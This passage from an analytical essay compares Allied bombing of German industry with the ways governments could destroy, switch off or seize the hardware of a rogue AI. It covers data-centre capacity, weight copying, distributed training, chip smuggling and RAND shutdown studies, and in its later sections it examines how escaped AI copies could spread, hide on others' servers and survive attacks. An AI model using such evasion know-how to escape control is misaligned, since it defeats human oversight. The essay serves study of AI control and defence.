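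McMorrow thinks the Allies should have given transport a higher priority earlier. American planners ranked it second among German target systems in 1941 and third in 1942, but left it out of the six leading systems in the 1943 bombing plan, just as dispersal was making it more important. His criticism is stronger for the summer of 1944 than for 1943. In 1943 the bomber force was much smaller, and the railways had spare capacity and could have repaired scattered damage quickly.

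### The electricity grid

The Allies never made the German power system a priority target. An American air plan of 1942, *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, proposed attacking it in five areas. The targets included switching and transformer stations as well as power plants, so that the Germans could not bring in electricity from elsewhere. The planners expected that destroying all of them would break down the whole country's supply. But electricity was not among the leading targets of 1943, partly because Allied planners had come to believe that the grid could replace power lost in one area with power from another.

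The Survey concluded that this belief was wrong. It judged that Germany had been short of power since the war began, and that generating stations and substations would have been difficult and slow to repair. Destroying five large stations would have removed 8 per cent of generating capacity, destroying the 45 largest almost 40 per cent, and destroying the 95 largest more than half.

Electricity producers also could not build up stocks to supply their customers after a raid, whereas stocks of other goods could delay the effects of bombing for several months, according to a German witness quoted by EUCMH (2022). A factory with plenty of steel and parts would still stop as soon as its power failed.

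In February 1944 a Dr Carl sent the official who managed Germany's power supply a report on the targets whose loss would bring down the system. Haywood Hansell, who helped write the American air plan of 1941, discusses the report in an appendix published by ibiblio. Carl expected the Allies to begin with a few substations linking the power districts, such as Brauweiler and Kelsterbach. Losing these would have made it much harder for the districts to share power.

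The Survey's evidence that power was short is fairly good, because it includes secret wartime minutes and memoranda whose writers had no reason to please Allied interrogators. Local failures also hurt production. The Ford truck plant at Cologne escaped attack, but its output fell sharply after bombs hit its suppliers and its power supply.

It is less certain that a campaign against the grid would have seriously affected war production. German officials may have underestimated their spare capacity, as the American railway experts did, and might have kept arms factories running by cutting off households and less important users. The bombers would also have had to hit dozens of stations and return before crews repaired them, and nobody knows how long repairs would have taken under sustained attack.

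## Where AI hardware is and how far its work can be split up

Some German officials feared that their electricity grid was a weak point. Data centres also depend on electricity, and stop as soon as the power fails unless their generators start in time. The largest AI data centres now use as much electricity as a city, and a handful of companies own most of the chips inside them. An operator can copy a finished AI model in minutes and run it on one or two machines, but training a new model of the most capable kind takes tens of thousands of chips or more, which are much harder to disperse.

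### What a data centre contains

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, one chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. Manufacturers usually put eight chips, each with its own fast memory, in a server. Operators then join thousands of servers with high-speed cables so that the servers can work on a single job.

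Transformers reduce the voltage of the grid supply, and generators take over during a power cut. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove it. If the cooling fails, densely packed servers overheat and shut down within minutes.

The AI model itself is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

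Chips vary greatly in computing power, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5. The measure ignores memory and the speed of connections between chips, which matter a lot for some jobs.

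### Who has the chips

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 large AI data centres with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table shows the five with the most computing capacity, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
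|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI then raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000, which lowers the ratio to about 5.5 per cent. Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much power for the same computing, because American export controls have kept Huawei from using the best chip factories.

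Even the biggest sites hold only a modest share of the world's AI chips. Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) gives a global total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate since March, it is now between 35 and 40 million. Colossus 2 would then have about 4 per cent of it, and the five largest sites together about an eighth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites that Epoch AI had identified by September held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing that month, and the rest was in places missing from the best public list.

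Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. These companies often rent their capacity to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, own very few of the chips they use. The company that can turn off the power at a site therefore often does not control the model running there.

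Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI sites together have less capacity than the one at New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known site in operation.

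### Copying and running a model

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a model with about 1.6 trillion weights, and let anyone download it. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, the file is about 800 gigabytes. It fits on a single large drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 11 minutes. Destroying a data centre would not affect copies already stored elsewhere.

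To run the model at a useful speed, an operator has to load all the weights into the chips' fast memory. A B200 has about 180 GB, so a server with eight of them has 1,440 GB. One server can hold the whole model and leave about 640 GB for the text being processed. An older server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so the operator would need two. At eight bits per weight, the file would double to 1,600 GB and need two B200 servers or three H100 servers.

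Eight chips draw about 8 kilowatts (kW), and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. One copy of V4-Pro would therefore need about 16 kW, which an ordinary commercial building can easily supply.

A server with eight B200s counts as 20 H100-equivalents. By that measure, the world had enough chips in March 2026 to run about a million copies of V4-Pro, and 1 per cent of those chips could have run 10,000. Some chips would be unsuitable or poorly connected, but if only a tenth of that 1 per cent were usable, they could still have run 1,000 copies. Each copy can handle many requests at once.

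Large numbers of copies are much harder to conceal. Running 100,000 would take about 1.6 GW of power, more than Colossus 2 has for its computing equipment. Because the copies do not need fast connections to each other, an operator could divide them among hundreds of smaller sites, but would still have to obtain 800,000 chips.

The operator does not have to own the machines either. In August 2026, an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showed that AI agents can get into computers nobody has given them access to, including another company's.

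### Training across distant sites

Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run separate copies. Each group of chips processes a different batch of text and works out how to adjust the weights. In the usual method, all the groups average their adjustments before starting the next batch, often every few seconds. For a model with 72 billion weights and two bytes per adjustment, they have to exchange 144 GB after each batch. The networks inside a data centre can do this quickly, but uploading 144 GB at 110 megabits a second would take almost three hours.

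Researchers have reduced this traffic by letting each group work alone for many steps and then share only its overall change. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained a model with 10 billion weights this way in 2024, using machines on three continents. The chips spent 83 per cent of their time computing and most of the rest waiting for data. With machines only in the United States, they spent 96 per cent of their time computing.

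*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which about 20 groups of eight B200s trained a model with 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet. Each group computed for about 20 minutes and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94 per cent of the time. The groups kept the exchanges short partly by sending only the most important changes, heavily compressed. At 110 megabits a second, a group can upload about 1 GB in 70 seconds, less than a hundredth of the 144 GB in a full exchange. The model performed about as well as models trained in a single place with similar amounts of computing.

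Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2026 for a model with 12 billion weights. It used four regions of the United States connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, speeds available to many ordinary data centres. Distance and slow connections therefore reduced the efficiency of these projects only slightly.

But the models were small by current standards. *Covenant-72B* used about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual estimate is six operations per weight for each token, which puts the run at about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Colossus 2 has a theoretical maximum of about 2.9 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. At a fifth of that speed, it could do the same work in about 14 minutes, and nearly 10,000 times as much in three months.

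Nobody has shown that scattered training works on anything like that scale. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running the finished one, so a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) may not fit in the memory of eight chips during training. Each group would then need more chips. Adding groups also tends to make each one's work less useful, because their copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

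Some parts of training are easier to divide. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and then adjust its weights according to the results. Most of the work is running copies of the model, which can happen almost anywhere. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way on scattered machines. Sending a new version to the machines running the copies took about 14 minutes, but they could keep using the old version in the meantime.

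Large companies can also link a few big sites by dedicated fibre. Microsoft has built such a network between its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 Epoch AI analysis, concluded that a company could divide a 10 GW training run among about two dozen sites spread over thousands of miles. Each site would need an average of more than 400 megawatts (MW), over twice what Horinger uses for computing. A company that split its training this way could survive the loss of one site, but every site would still be easy to find.

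### What makes a large site visible

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need so much cooling. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of the Horinger data centre campus by counting the cooling units visible in satellite photographs and working out how much heat each could remove. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that this zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

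They also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured outlines because they had moved while the satellite was taking the picture. Allied analysts in 1944 had no comparable way to tell whether the machines under a damaged roof were running.

Construction can reveal a site well before it begins operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, about 20 months before any of the AI buildings began operating. By August 2026, three buildings with a combined 170 MW were running. Epoch AI also searches news reports, permits and company announcements for new sites. A government could examine electricity records as well, which would show a site's power consumption more directly than photographs of its roof.

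The photographs show much less about the chips, so Cottier and Bye had to infer the types and numbers at Horinger from Huawei's sales and the dates the buildings opened. Their central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Public searches are also much weaker in China. Only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's September list were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies may know of more Chinese sites.

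Purchase records help analysts find chips that are not in large, recognisable buildings. Few companies design AI chips, so analysts can estimate total sales from those companies' financial reports, and customs records show roughly which countries received the chips. Neither source shows what happens to a server after its first buyer resells it.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought chips worth 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. About 33,000 servers with eight B200s each would provide the same capacity.

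Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and the combined 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates rely on press investigations and share some cases. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling remains undiscovered; Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of it.

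Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, uses this gap as evidence of smuggling, though customs records alone cannot prove it. In December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman put the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China at more than 1.5 GW in *No Red Flags*. If that figure includes cooling and other overheads, it means roughly 750,000 chips at 2 kW each.

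Chips can be hard to count even when the seller is looking for them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company and found about 86,000 of them, but later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but American officials suspect that some of its chips went to China.

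Comparing the power a shipment of servers needs with the data-centre capacity of the destination country can reveal that the stated destination is false. A Bangkok company, OBON, reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Grunewald points out that these would have needed over 100 MW of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred MW in total. This method works for a shipment of that size but not for a few dozen servers, which need less than 1 MW.

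Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in checking where chips are after they are sold. One method is to time a chip's reply to a computer in a known place. A signal travels about 125 miles through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so if the signal gets there and back within two thousandths of a second, the chip can be no more than about 125 miles away. If smugglers take the chip offline, it will not reply, which may alert the authorities but does not show where it has gone.

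Chinese companies can also legally rent many chips they cannot import. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts China's remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

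Renting servers hides who is using them. A satellite can show that a Malaysian data centre is running, but not whose model is on its servers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using this rented capacity unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are. Even with such a rule, a customer could hide behind other companies. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, the AI developer Moonshot rented banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online drinks seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

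Small clusters are the hardest to find because they need no special building. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most do ordinary computing, but many could make room for a few AI servers with no change visible from outside.

### How long replacement takes

A company that lost its hardware would easily find a few chips but might need years to restore a large site. The table gives approximate times for each part under normal conditions. Only the transformer times include the wait for a place in the supplier's queue.

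| What has to be replaced | Approximate time | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3 to 4 months to make | TSMC; memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Servers in an existing building | 3 months to install | Supermicro, Dell and others |
| Large power transformer | About 2½ years | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and others |
| Large data centre | Up to 2 years | Cloud companies and their contractors |
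| Advanced chip factory | 3 to 4 years | TSMC, with key machines from ASML |

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading chips, whichever company designed them. Live in the Future's *AI & Computing*, a website that is not an especially strong source, says that TSMC needs about two months to make the main part of a chip and another four to six weeks to package it with memory. Buyers usually wait longer because demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for this type of packaging.

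Chip production is now so large that supply might not be the main obstacle to rebuilding a single site. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom would match the capacity of Colossus 2 in about ten weeks. Google wants those chips for its own data centres, so anyone else would have to outbid it or get a government to intervene.

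The same growth means that most of the world's AI chips are fairly new. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the whole stock equals about 13 months of sales at the current rate. Manufacturers could therefore replace half of it in six or seven months if their factories were intact and buyers had enough buildings and power.

Power is often the slowest part. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, reported in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer. A company might avoid the wait by taking over another site or bringing in gas turbines. It would have good reason to pay for either, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime.

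The effects of losing the chip factories would last much longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, although it already had the designs, trained engineers and suppliers. The most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the patterns on the chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and one machine can weigh 165 tons.

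China has a separate supply chain for Huawei's chips, which could keep operating if TSMC stopped. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

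## Destroying, switching off or seizing an AI's hardware

A government could try to stop a dangerous AI by destroying the machines running it, cutting off their power or network connections, or taking legal possession of them. The Allies had only the first option because they controlled nothing inside Germany. A government today could often start by calling the data centre's owner, since a few companies own most AI chips and most of those chips are in the United States. All three methods become much harder once copies of the AI run in many countries.

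### Who can order each method

The table gives rough estimates for a single site that the authorities have already identified.

| Method | Who can order it | Time to take effect | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | A government, usually through its armed forces | Minutes, once the weapons arrive | Months without service, and the loss of any data not copied elsewhere |
| Disconnection | The owner, or a government that can compel the owner or the power company | Minutes to hours | No service until reconnection, but stored data survive |
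| Seizure | A court or government, on its own territory | Hours to days, or longer if the owner resists | No service while the authorities hold the machines |

Disconnection is usually the cheapest method, because the owner already has staff and controls on site. A cooperative owner can also switch off only the servers the AI is using and leave other customers' machines running. Seizure takes longer but gives investigators the model weights and records to study. If the site is abroad, a government needs the host country's help, and without it the only options are sabotage or an attack.

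If the five largest owners of AI chips had switched them all off in March 2026, other owners would still have had about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, enough to run nearly 300,000 copies of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. This assumes that the five still held the 71 per cent of capacity they had at the end of 2025. An AI could not simply take all the remaining chips, since their owners are using them for other work. Even so, a shutdown by five companies could stop much of the world's large-scale training without reaching every copy of a finished model.

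Governments also have less influence over a model that anyone can download. RAND ran three crisis exercises in Europe in which criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Halfway through, the organisers introduced an equally capable rival model with freely available weights. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, this removed the leverage officials had held over a single developer.

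### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, Iran used drones to damage three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

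AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with several "availability zones" that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. This works well when failures are unrelated. The drones knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. As a result, customers who relied on a second zone also lost service.

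Amazon's Bahrain region suffered another disruption later in March, the second to hit the company's Gulf infrastructure that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline. Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that at the end of April Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months.

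On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, as Markovic reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

The software recovered much faster than the buildings. Within days, the delivery companies Careem and Talabat and several financial firms were working again, some from AWS sites in Europe, America or Asia, according to the business news site EnterpriseAM. The app of ADCB, a large bank, was still down then. By September, most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

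Leuna, by contrast, restarted about ten days after its first raid, in which 95 tons of bombs exploded inside the works. The drones carried far less explosive, yet the worst-hit AWS sites were still out of service after six months. Lack of money is probably not the reason, since Haranas puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. Data centres are probably more fragile than fuel plants, because water ruins closely packed electronics. Amazon also had less reason to hurry than Geilenberg's repair crews, because most of its customers had already left and new equipment might have been hit again. An organisation that needed a particular data centre might therefore repair it faster than Amazon did.

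### Shutting down the internet

If copies of an AI had spread around the world, a government might try to stop them from communicating. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assessed this and two other drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed that the AI was about to cause a catastrophe, and chose measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, by itself and with worldwide effect. He left out air strikes on data centres and power stations because he thought they would be difficult to carry out worldwide.

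The government could try to disrupt the internet by interfering with the system that routes traffic between networks. It would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. It could instead target the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the directory's 13 main servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer thinks targeting the directory might be more practical, but other computers keep copies of it, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. He doubts that either measure would stop a very capable AI.

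Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough but far more work. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, because it is so concentrated. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which Vermeer considers impossible in the time available.

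None of these measures would remove the AI from machines it was already using. People would have to find and clear those machines without the internet, while banks, emergency services and industrial control systems were failing. Vermeer therefore regards a shutdown as a way to contain an AI while people eliminate it by some other method.

### Electromagnetic pulse and hostile software

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor and possibly destroy the small components attached to it. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field about tenfold, cutting the 500 volts to about 50. Many large computing facilities are built in ways that would provide some shielding.

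The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. The explosion must occur less than about 60 miles up to produce the maximum field on the ground, and the field then exceeds three quarters of that maximum over roughly 39,000 square miles. Vermeer calculates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

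Vermeer lists several conditions that would all have to hold before an attack using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse made sense. The pulse would have to damage enough equipment, which nobody can establish without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons. The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight it. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, even though the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would be met. Where the authorities know which data centres matter, he suggests cutting the power to those data centres instead.

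The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread between computers and use up the processing time that the rogue AI needs. Others would find the AI and delete it. These programs would have an important advantage because governments could run them on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could get access to. But a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control. Vermeer rates this option as more promising than the others, though highly speculative. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance.

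### What officials wanted in the RAND exercises

RAND also tested how American officials might respond, in four exercises held from the spring of 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Infinite Potential*. Each group of 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the President's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and most of the others were policy analysts.

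At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and spread across the world, and were taking over factories.

The players' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They could not easily do both. The Allies did not have this difficulty because they knew who ran the factories they bombed.

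Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But the players thought the government was poorly prepared to shut down connected machines like robots and vehicles. It did not know exactly which systems to turn off, and it would need help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were foreign. In every exercise the players also wanted a channel to China that both governments had set up before the crisis.

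The exercises are better evidence of what officials lacked than of what would work, because the organisers decided in advance that the AI would spread everywhere, so the players never had a chance to contain it early.

### Preparing to halt AI by agreement

Governments could avoid much of this improvisation by building the means of control beforehand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what this would involve and rates how ready each technology is.

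They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, fitting data centres with switches that disable the chips, or verifying that a chip factory has closed. Chips that securely report their own location or enforce limits on their own use are much further off, and no working prototypes exist. Authorities would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors and records for now.

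The high ratings apply only to the technology. Smugglers have repeatedly got chips past American export controls, and tracking new shipments does not locate all the older chips.

To prevent a dangerous AI model from being created, governments can concentrate on the large sites capable of training it. Once the model exists, they have to control the far more numerous machines that can run it. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing its use becomes very difficult if malicious users or the public get the weights. They hope governments could leave ordinary consumer computers alone, but think this might not be possible if dangerous models had already spread or needed very little computing power.

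One of their plans is to stop making new AI chips. Chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rival countries could check fairly easily that they had closed. But the factories are "deep" targets in the London economists' sense. Closing them would stop the stock of chips from growing but would not switch off chips already in use. The plan would therefore work best before anyone had built enough hardware for a dangerous AI.

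### Threatening sabotage

Rival governments might never agree on inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that does not require them to trust each other. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that could produce a destabilising AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combine it with export controls and tight security for model weights, to keep the technology from terrorists and other rogue groups.

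The threat is most believable against the largest training sites, which are easy to find and, judging by the damage in the Gulf, easy to disable. Sabotage that delayed a training run for several months, without permanently destroying the site, might be enough to get a rival to negotiate.

Timing is the main difficulty. A saboteur has to act before training finishes, because afterwards the rival can store copies of the weights elsewhere. The saboteur therefore needs to know how far the project has got. Even the number of chips at Huawei's Horinger site is uncertain by a factor of about four, and satellite photographs don't show what a model can do. A government might wait too long for clear evidence or attack a harmless project on weak evidence.

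A limited attack could also make the next one harder. After the first Schweinfurt raids, the Germans used a four-month pause to disperse their ball-bearing machinery. A government whose data centre had been sabotaged might similarly divide its next training run among several sites and guard them better. It might also retaliate, which would be especially dangerous if both countries had nuclear weapons.

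Supporters could reply that a government would foresee all this and hold back before anyone had to carry out the threat. That would depend largely on both sides agreeing on which projects were dangerous enough to attack. The threat also works only on governments, and once an AI had escaped its developer's control, the developer's government could no longer call off the AI.

### Spare capacity and split production

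How much an AI resembles German industry depends on what it is doing with its chips. Training a new frontier model is like making synthetic fuel at Leuna, because both need a lot of equipment working closely together. Running copies of a finished model is more like making small aircraft parts, except that each copy works on its own.

German aircraft firms could make up for losses by adding a second shift in factories that stood idle at night. AI chips offer less slack, because servers can already run day and night and customers want more capacity than they can get. Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. An AI that lost a large training site would therefore find it harder than a German firm did to replace the lost output with spare capacity.

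An AI that only needed to keep running could lose almost all of its hardware and survive, since one copy of a large model fits on a single server. Bombing held Leuna to an average of 9 per cent of its capacity, which was enough to help ground the Luftwaffe. A similar reduction in an AI's hardware, from 100,000 copies to 9,000, would make it much weaker, but it might still be dangerous.

An AI running separate copies can also split up its work more easily than Germany could. If it uses ten equal sites and each has an 80 per cent chance of operating on a given day, then on average 80 per cent of its copies will be running. A German assembly hall that needed sections from ten places, each with the same chance of arriving, would have had all of them only 11 per cent of the time. A training run that needed all ten sites at once would be equally vulnerable, unless its developers had designed it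 to continue when a site dropped out.

### Hardened and hidden sites

Rock and concrete would protect a large data centre less well than they protected a German factory, because an underground site still needs equipment that can release the chips' heat outside and cables to bring in power. Damage to such outside services stopped work at the Goldfisch mine. The UAE is nevertheless considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Such sites might well survive small drones, which were enough to disable the existing buildings.

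A large AI site is also harder to hide than Messerschmitt's forest workshops were, because satellites can photograph its construction and cooling equipment. Analysts would probably notice a site the size of Colossus 2, though they might not know whose model was running there.

Small groups of servers are much easier to overlook from outside. But a German firm's managers and workers helped to conceal its factories, whereas a rogue AI on someone else's machines would have to hide from their owner. Owners can inspect their equipment, electricity use and customers' accounts, which Allied photographers could not. Concealment would therefore depend heavily on how carefully thousands of companies checked their own systems.

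### Repair and repeated attack

An AI would probably find it harder to recover from damage to a building than Germany did. Allied bombers had to return to the Leuna fuel plant about every two weeks to keep its output low. If a single strike closes a data centre for six months, two strikes a year would keep it shut. Replacing large power transformers alone can take more than two years.

The AI itself could be running again within minutes if someone had saved its weights and could load them onto any suitable free server. The customers of the damaged AWS sites needed days, mostly because they had to move data and rebuild complete services. The attacker therefore needs to prevent copies from restarting elsewhere, which is a different task from preventing repairs.

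The number of copies of an AI falls only if defenders remove them faster than new ones are made. If defenders find and remove half of the copies each week, the total falls only if the remaining half fail to double before the next week. If the remaining copies grow by 50 per cent each week, 1,000 copies become 750 after one week and about 56 after ten. If they triple, 1,000 copies become 1,500 after one week and more than 57,000 after ten. A shortage of usable chips would eventually stop this growth, so reducing the supply of unguarded machines helps defenders even when they cannot find copies any faster.

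Disconnection and seizure have a further advantage over bombing. The Allies had to return because German crews controlled the ground between raids and could repair the damage. Police or company staff who have switched off a data centre can stay there and prevent anyone from repairing or restarting it.

### Dependence on power and supplies

An AI depends on electricity more completely than German industry depended on the railways. Factories had stocks of coal, steel and parts that kept them working for months after the heavy transport raids began. A data centre's batteries and generator fuel last only a limited time, so cutting the power at a known site would work much faster than cutting a railway did.

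Cutting the network would have less effect, because a copy of an AI can go on computing without a connection, whereas an aircraft factory without trains soon had nothing to assemble. Disconnection would stop the copy from receiving information, coordinating with other copies or acting on distant machines, which might make it harmless until it was reconnected. Large training runs spread over several sites would suffer more.

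In the long run an AI also needs new chips. It would depend mainly on TSMC for them, while the German aircraft firms had many suppliers, so it would be in a far worse position than they were. But losing TSMC's factories would do little immediate harm to an AI already running, because servers can work for years and, unlike aviation fuel, are not used up.

### What Germany had and an AI would lack

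The strongest argument that the German record exaggerates an AI's resilience is that Germany was a state. It had police, an army and anti-aircraft guns, and it could force hundreds of thousands of people to repair its fuel plants and dig its tunnels. A rogue AI would at first have none of this. It would use chips, electricity and buildings that belonged to other people, and those people could refuse to repair a damaged server or renew a contract.

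Most of the hardware is also in countries whose governments might want to stop the AI. The Allies lost thousands of aircrew trying to bomb factories that cooperative owners could have closed in an afternoon. They attacked Leuna 22 times, which would have been unnecessary if its managers had been on the Allied side.

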